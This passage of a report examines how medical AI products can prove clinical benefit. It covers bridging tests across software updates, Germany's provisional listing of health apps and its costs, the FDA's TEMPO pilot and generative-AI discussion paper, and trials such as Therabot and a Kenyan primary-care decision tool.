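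The two versions gave the same result for 96.7% of patients and different results for only about ten. Version 2 found three more patients with the disease, raising sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6%, and wrongly flagged three fewer without it, raising specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The true change in sensitivity could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1. The plan allowed a loss of up to 10 points, so version 2 passed. If the company had tested each version on a separate group of patients, it would have needed roughly 300 patients with the disease in each group.

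But the 10-point margin was generous. Version 1 found only 41% of patients with the disease, so a version that found 32% might have been acceptable, even though it would have missed more than a fifth of the patients the first version caught. The researchers also reused the patients from the original study. This makes the comparison clean, but a maker that keeps choosing between candidate versions by their results on the same patients will eventually pick one that performs unusually well on them.

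### What a bridging test misses

An update can reduce clinical benefit without changing sensitivity. In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, 30 are aggressive and 70 grow slowly. Version 1 finds 28 of the aggressive cancers and 62 of the others, while version 2 finds 22 and 68. Both have a sensitivity of 90%, but version 2 misses six more of the cancers that are most likely to kill. A maker should therefore report results by severity and have experts examine the cases on which the versions disagree.

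A test on stored cases also doesn't involve the staff who would use the software. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that Fibresolve could speed up treatment, since the typical patient waited 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis, and drugs can slow the decline in lung function. Their test measured neither the time to treatment nor patients' health. It is good evidence that version 2 is about as accurate as version 1, but similar accuracy supports a claim that version 2 helps patients only if version 1 has been shown to help them.

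The best data for a bridging test come from the trial that showed the benefit. If the hospitals have kept the scans from MASAI, researchers could run the current version of Transpara on scans of the 420 cancers in the AI group and see whether it scores the same ones as high-risk as the trial version did. With a 5-point margin, 420 cases would be enough even if the two versions disagreed on 13% of them. Researchers would still have to assume that radiologists would respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

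### Trials that can continue through an update

Some trial results depend less on the software version because the trial tests a whole care pathway. In the ACCESS trial, an AI system called IDx-DR raised the share of young people with diabetes who had an eye examination, largely because the examination was available on the spot. An equally accurate update would have changed this result very little. A trial protocol could specify who gets the examination and what happens to people with a positive result, then allow any update that passes a bridging test. This approach works less well for polyp-marking software, whose value depends on which polyps it finds.

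Randomising within routine care, as the American trial PRISM does with mammograms, also works well when the AI is updated. If an update came halfway through such a trial, researchers could still compare scans read with and without AI in the same month. They would need to record which version read each scan. The overall result would show whether the product helps when hospitals use it with its maker's updates, which is what a hospital most needs to know. But the average could hide one bad version. If a trial were divided equally among three versions, the uncertainty about each one's effect would be about 1.7 times as large as for the whole trial.

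Researchers could also test an update by giving it to randomly chosen hospitals a few months before others. Companies may find this fairly easy, since the FDA observed during its pilot that software makers were increasingly able to compare versions in live use. This would show whether the new version is better than the old one, but it would establish a benefit over care without the software only if an earlier trial had compared the old version with such care.

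Deaths are usually too rare for this comparison. In the earlier sepsis example, alerts cut deaths among flagged patients from 5% to 4.5%. To rule out that an update had lost half that benefit, a trial would need about 108,000 flagged patients in each group, nearly four times as many as the original trial. No company could do that for every release. For most updates, a regulator would have to accept a bridging test along with measures such as the number of alerts and the time to antibiotics. It would ask for a new outcome trial only when an update changes how staff use the software.

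## German health apps, the TEMPO pilot and generative AI: proof after market entry

Much of the best evidence on medical AI has come after the products went on sale, usually because independent researchers chose to study them. Some governments now plan for such evidence by letting a product onto the market early and requiring its maker to gather data while patients use it. Germany has run such a scheme for health apps since 2020, and the United States began a looser one in July 2026. The FDA is also considering the idea for generative AI, which writes text or produces images.

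### Germany's separate tests for sale and payment

A 2019 German law lets doctors and psychotherapists prescribe certain health apps and requires statutory health insurers to pay for them. Most do not rely on AI. They offer, for example, therapy exercises or help with losing weight, and about half are for mental illness. The scheme is still a useful comparison because it requires small software companies to prove that their apps make patients better off.

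An app must meet European device law before it can be sold, and therefore before insurers pay for it. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive impact on a person's health, expressed in meaningful, measurable outcomes that are relevant to patients. The definition is broader than the similar standard in the 2019 *Science* proposal because it also covers outcomes related to diagnosis, and positive effects on public health or on how doctors manage patients.

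Under EU guidance from 2020, the benefit of medical software may also lie in providing accurate information, because the patient's outcome depends on later treatment. A maker can therefore often satisfy the rule by showing that the program's output is linked to the condition, that the program works reliably, and that its results are clinically relevant for the intended patients. For diagnostic software, proof of clinical validity can thus be enough to establish "clinical benefit" in Europe.

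The German payment law requires more. The maker must show a "positive care effect". According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, this can be either a medical benefit, such as better health or quality of life, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as easier access to treatment. The maker normally needs a study comparing people who use the app with people who don't, so accuracy alone is not enough. The study does not have to be randomised.

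Germany's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has three months to assess an application to list a health app. If the maker of a lower-risk app has no proof yet, it can ask for a provisional listing. It then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to provide the proof, and insurers pay for the app in the meantime. Apps in a higher risk class must have the proof before they are listed.

| Apps listed from 2020 to the end of 2025 | Number |
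|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional at first, later confirmed | 34 |
| Provisional at first, later removed | 16 |
| Still provisional | 10 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 apps that had finished their provisional period, 34 (68%) were confirmed and 16 (32%) were removed. About one in five of the confirmed apps had their original uses limited. Makers presumably entered the scheme expecting to succeed, so the removals suggest that their confidence does not reliably predict benefit. Some of the removed apps may still have helped people, since a study can miss a benefit if it is too small or badly run, but insurers had no good evidence that they did.

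The 48 permanent listings also show that proof of this kind is feasible for small companies, at least when the outcome is easy to measure. Someone with depression can fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms after a few months, whereas the maker of breast-screening software would have to wait years for interval cancers to appear.

### The cost of apps that failed

The German scheme's biggest problem is its pricing. A maker can set its own price for the first year, and prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077. A negotiated price applies from the 13th month, but insurers can't negotiate it until the provisional period ends. Until then they pay the maker's price, and afterwards they claim back the difference. Makers' prices averaged €544 in the latest year, while negotiated prices averaged €227.

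If an app fails, the price from the 13th month is usually set at zero, so the maker keeps the first year's money and owes insurers everything they have paid since then. But a company whose only product has just lost its funding may be unable to repay anything, and nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025.

The worst case so far is sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. The federal institute listed it provisionally in October 2022 and removed it 24 months later for lack of proof. The maker went to court, and the court ordered the institute to relist the app while the case continued. Insurers kept paying €690 for it, even after the maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025. The app came off the list in January 2026, after a higher court's decision. Insurers could be owed more than €10 million and do not expect to recover it.

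GKV-Spitzenverband, which represents Germany's statutory health insurers, wants parliament to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. BVMed, which represents German medical technology companies, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and wants a debate about whether some evidence requirements are opaque or too high.

The insurers' figures are a stronger argument for changing the prices than for ending provisional listing. Insurers paid nearly €8 million in first-year fees for apps that were later removed, and they could lose more than €25 million in claims on removed apps. If they recover none of those claims, their total loss will be about €33 million, or 8% of the roughly €400 million they have spent on all the apps. They lost more to high first-year prices, which cost them an extra €56 million compared with the average negotiated price.

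Ending provisional listing would have kept out the 16 apps that failed, but it would also have delayed the 34 that succeeded. Parliament could instead set a low price, or hold part of the payment in a separate account, until the manufacturer proves a benefit. Insurers would then lose much less money if a manufacturer became insolvent.

### TEMPO and the ACCESS payment model

In Germany, an app must be legal to sell before insurers pay for it. The American pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), goes further by letting companies offer a device for a use the FDA has not authorised. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* explains that the agency may agree not to enforce certain rules against a participant, including the requirement for premarket authorisation. A company can also ask for relief from the rules on research ethics committees and informed consent.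 In return, it must collect data on patient outcomes and report to the FDA.

Participants can use this freedom only in care covered by ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare payment model (unrelated to the eye-screening trial of the same name). Under ACCESS, Medicare makes recurring payments for managing a patient's chronic condition and rewards measured health improvements, rather than paying for each service. The first group of providers began in July 2026. The programme started with conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, and by September the government was extending it to more (Landi, 2026, *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*).

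The FDA plans to choose up to about 40 device makers for the TEMPO pilot. Their devices must not pose a serious risk, and there must be a "reasonable expectation" that they could benefit patients, a much lower standard than proof. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for the uses in the pilot.

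Four companies had joined by August 21, 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*.

| Company | Device | Intended patients | Generative AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose readings combined with AI-driven guidance | People with or at risk of prediabetes or type 2 diabetes | Not reported for this device |
| Cadence Solutions | Software that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs | Adults with stage 2 hypertension | Yes |
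| Limbic | An AI voice agent that provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety | Yes |
| SonderMind | A smartphone app used alongside therapy or medication | Adults aged 22 or over with moderate depression or anxiety | Not reported for this device |

A clinician oversees Limbic's service, and MedTech Dive reports that SonderMind's app is not for people who are suicidal or have psychosis, mania or post-traumatic stress disorder. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that providers also have to get extra consent from patients before using a TEMPO device.

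All four companies intend their devices to improve patients' outcomes, whereas most makers of AI devices claim much less. Since the evidence a maker needs depends heavily on what it claims, TEMPO should push companies towards the kind of evidence that the 2019 proposal called for. The FDA expects participants to apply for authorisation eventually, using data from the pilot. Whether those data prove benefit will depend on how the companies collect them.

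### Could the pilot show that a device works?

Patients often improve for reasons unrelated to a device. One common reason is regression to the mean. People tend to enter a programme when their symptoms or test results are unusually bad, and the next measurement is usually closer to their normal level.

Suppose a programme enrols adults whose systolic blood pressure, the upper number, is 150 or higher at a single reading. Readings in the population they come from average 135, with a standard deviation of 15, and 36% of the variation comes from day-to-day changes within the same person. The people enrolled will average about 158 at the first reading. At the second they will average about 150 without any treatment, and about half of them will be below the enrolment cutoff.

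If the device really lowers blood pressure by 5 points, its maker will see an average fall of 13, because 8 points of the fall would happen without it. If the device does nothing, a payer that rewarded every reading below 150 would still pay for about half the patients. Averaging several readings before enrolment could reduce this problem, but blood pressure might also fall because patients change their drugs or start exercising during the same months.

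Benefit is harder still to prove for depression apps, because many episodes improve with time. People who dislike an app may also stop using it and never complete the final questionnaire, leaving the maker with data mainly from people it suited.

The FDA asks applicants for performance goals and a statistical analysis plan. A performance goal is a fixed target, and reaching it can be convincing evidence that a device works if the target is far above anything patients normally achieve without the device. A comparison group provides much better evidence of modest improvements. The FDA doesn't list one among the information it asks for, although a company could include one in its plan.

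A randomised comparison would not have to be large. The company could give the device to half the patients immediately and to the other half three months later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in blood pressure, with a standard deviation of 15, it would need about 140 patients in each group. ACCESS already requires providers to measure outcomes, so most of the extra work would be in assigning patients at random. Without random assignment, the company could collect data on thousands of patients and still not know whether the device helped.

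Germany has a similar problem with its plans for linking pay to results. Under price agreements since January 2026, part of what makers are paid for an app is supposed to depend on its success. A draft rule would require makers, from April 2027, to report how often patients use an app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they say they feel. Insurers and makers rarely agree about these apps, but both say that collecting this data will create paperwork and that nobody will learn anything from it. They have a point, because figures on users alone can't show how the same people would have done without the app. The comparative study an app needs for permanent listing is better evidence.

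### Testing generative AI like a trainee doctor

Generative AI is hard to test with the methods used for ordinary devices. A program that looks for a blocked artery gives a yes or no for each scan, so its maker can test it on a few hundred scans. A chatbot can be asked almost anything and can answer the same question in different ways. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI.

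On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on what to do about this. It is not a policy or even draft guidance, as the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* makes clear. The agency suggests judging the risk of each function on two scales:

- **What the software does.** At the low end, it gives information without telling anyone what to do. Further up, it directs an action, then takes an action under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts on its own.
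- **What happens if someone relies on a wrong answer.** The consequences range from limited to severe.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for future heart risk, which leaves the decision to the reader, with advice to go to an emergency department. A single conversation can move from information to advice, as when a patient asks what causes chest pain and ends up being told to stay at home. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for clinicians, because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer.

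The agency would then evaluate the product in two parts, loosely based on how doctors qualify. The first is benchmarking, which resembles an exam: the maker runs the finished product through standard tests of its medical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to cope with unfamiliar cases. The second is clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists five methods in order of increasing rigour.

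| Method | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device responds to real patients' past information | Whether its answers would have been right |
| Shadow deployment | It runs on current cases, but nobody acts on its output | Whether it copes with ordinary clinical data |
| Standardised patient interactions | It deals with people playing set patient roles | Whether it asks good questions and gives safe advice |
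| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output | Whether experts agree with it |
| Prospective study | The maker follows new cases under a set plan | Whether patients benefit, if there is a comparison group and the study measures their health |

Only the last method can test clinical benefit directly, and the FDA says that not every device would need it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) concludes that the agency does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The FDA also has not explained which tests would apply at each level of risk.

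The comparison with doctors is a good argument against requiring an outcome trial for every medical AI product. New doctors pass exams and work under supervision before practising on their own, and the public mostly accepts this as enough, without a trial showing that their patients live longer.

But a doctor's exam result is reassuring partly because thousands of earlier graduates have done the same job, so people know a lot about how doctors behave after they pass. A new doctor can also examine the patient, follow up and ask a colleague for help. A chatbot with the same marks may be doing a different job, such as advising a frightened person at home who has left out the most important symptom. Its score measures how it handles well-described cases. It doesn't measure whether patients describe their cases well and follow the advice, just as the accuracy of a sepsis alert doesn't measure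 whether nurses respond to it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, dislikes the comparison for another reason. It argues in its comments to the FDA that "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability that the software may not have. It wants makers to test particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to state where the system is unreliable. This is sensible and would also make benefit easier to test, since a trial needs a definite use to study.

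### Language models in trials with patients

Researchers have already tested generative AI on more than exam questions. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

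Among participants with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Without a control group, that 2.6-point fall would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. The 3.5-point difference between the groups is large enough to matter to patients.

It is unclear how much of that difference came from the chatbot's therapy. People on a waiting list may feel worse because they know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app may expect to feel better. The participants also rated their own symptoms. The trial therefore supports the claim that Therabot is better than waiting, at least for a few weeks, but not that it is as good as a therapist. The result also may not apply to Limbic's phone service, which is a different product for older patients.

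A much larger study in Kenya, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a language-model tool at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool checked clinicians' notes and decisions during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the research.

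The researchers also asked patients how they felt afterwards and found no statistically significant difference. The tool could still have been useful. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, so even a real reduction in errors would change the average very little. Under the 2019 proposal, a reduction in misdiagnoses would have counted as a meaningful endpoint, and the tool did well on that measure. To meet a rule that required patients to feel better, the researchers would have needed either a much larger study or one limited to serious illnesses.

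Both studies were practical to run and took only weeks or months. This weakens the objection that generative AI changes too fast for trials, at least for uses where the benefit should appear quickly.

### Trading uncertainty for monitoring

The most important question in the FDA's paper is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. Makers might rerun the benchmarks regularly, have clinicians review a sample of conversations and watch for a decline in performance. They would also need to notice when another company updates the underlying language model, since that can change a product even when its maker has altered nothing. Change control plans would cover only updates the maker had foreseen.

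This kind of monitoring would reduce uncertainty about accuracy and safety, but not about whether the product makes users healthier. If the FDA accepts a product without proof that it helps, later studies have to measure patients' health and include a comparison group to supply the missing proof.

The FDA also might not make the trade. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that older FDA guidance already lets the agency rely on later data when questions remain about effectiveness, but in her experience as a regulatory specialist, the agency has been reluctant to do so. She also thinks the FDA has skipped a basic step by not saying how makers should set the pass mark for a product whose answers vary.

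ATA Action, the telehealth companies' lobby group, wants the FDA to compare the software with the care that patients would realistically get without it. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, describes the alternative in some rural and poor areas as a six-month wait or no care at all.

A mediocre chatbot could well be better than nothing, but that is a reason to test it against a waiting list, as the Therabot researchers did, rather than skip the test. The label should then claim only what that comparison showed. A clinic with plenty of therapists shouldn't replace them with software that has only been shown to work better than a waiting list.

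Companies are less keen on the monitoring they would have to accept in exchange for earlier access. In comments on an earlier FDA request, the industry group AdvaMed opposed new requirements for all AI devices and argued that existing quality rules were enough, according to MedTech Dive. If the FDA relaxed the evidence needed before sale and also gave way on monitoring, patients would be using devices with less evidence behind them and no extra monitoring to make up for it.

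People outside the industry mostly want more oversight after sale. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and that vendors do not always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. His concern is hard to address through device law, because stricter rules for medical devices would not cover the health questions many people already ask general chatbots.

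Covington expects that the formal rules could take months or years. The FDA has not said whether it has the legal power to do everything in its paper. In October, a senator released a draft bill that would give the agency new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### How much could a staged scheme prove?

Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose survey found outcome trials for only three of 1,357 AI devices, propose a more definite sequence. AuntMinnie describes its three stages:

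1. Before clearance, the maker tests the software on varied past data and reports which groups of people the data came from.
2. Around the time of clearance, it runs a prospective study of at least 500 patients in ordinary care.
3. After clearance, it runs an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres, with the subgroup analyses chosen in advance.

The sizes are realistic for some products and far too small for others. The table shows the smallest effect that a randomised trial with two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting. The blood pressure row uses the same standard deviation as before.

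| Outcome without the software | 500 patients | 2,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure | A fall of 3.8 points | A fall of 1.9 points |
| 30% of patients return to hospital | A fall to 19% | A fall to 24% |
| 10% of patients have a serious complication | A fall to 3.7% | A fall to 6.6% |
| 1% of patients die | Not detectable | A fall to about 0.1% |

Even the 500-patient study could be enough to measure an effect on blood pressure if it had a control group. A trial of 2,000 patients would detect a substantial reduction in hospital readmissions but miss a modest one. If 1% of patients would otherwise die, a trial of that size could show a benefit only if the software prevented about nine deaths in ten, which no warning system is likely to do. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to study interval cancers. A fixed minimum of 2,000 could therefore produce many trials that find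 "no significant difference" for software that works. The regulator should ask for a trial size that suits the outcome being measured.

The team's simplest and perhaps most useful suggestion is that the FDA require makers to register prospective trials of moderate- and high-risk AI devices in advance. Registration would cost very little, and outsiders could see when a promised trial had stopped or its results were never reported.

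The schemes differ most in what happens if the proof never comes.

| Scheme | Evidence before entry | Deadline for proof | If the proof never comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| German apps, provisional listing | Compliance with European device law and a plan for a study | 12 months, or 24 at most | Insurers stop paying, but the app can stay on sale |
| TEMPO | Reasonable expectation of benefit | Agreed with each maker | The FDA can start enforcing the rules again |
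| FDA's ideas for generative AI | Benchmarks and some clinical confirmation | Not settled | Not settled |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues' stages | Accuracy on past data, then a study of 500 patients | After clearance | Insurers could refuse to pay |

Germany has the clearest default, because an app comes off the list if its maker does nothing. Delay therefore hurts the company unless a court steps in. In TEMPO, the FDA would have to act against a device that patients and clinics were already using. That will be easier with 40 small companies than it was with the Epic sepsis model, but an official would still have to make an unpopular decision. The agency could avoid this by giving each participant a written date on which its permission ends unless it has applied for authorisation.

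Ordinary FDA clearances don't expire, so a deadline for proof that applied to all AI devices would probably need an act of Congress. Medicare and private insurers can set conditions on payment sooner, and the survey team, quoted in AuntMinnie, wants them to pay for demonstrated benefit rather than regulatory status. Payment conditions work best when the insurer pays separately for the product, as German insurers do for each app and Medicare once did for mammography CAD. Hospitals buy much of their AI out of their own budgets or get it with a scanner or records system, and in those cases an insurer has no separate payment to withhold.
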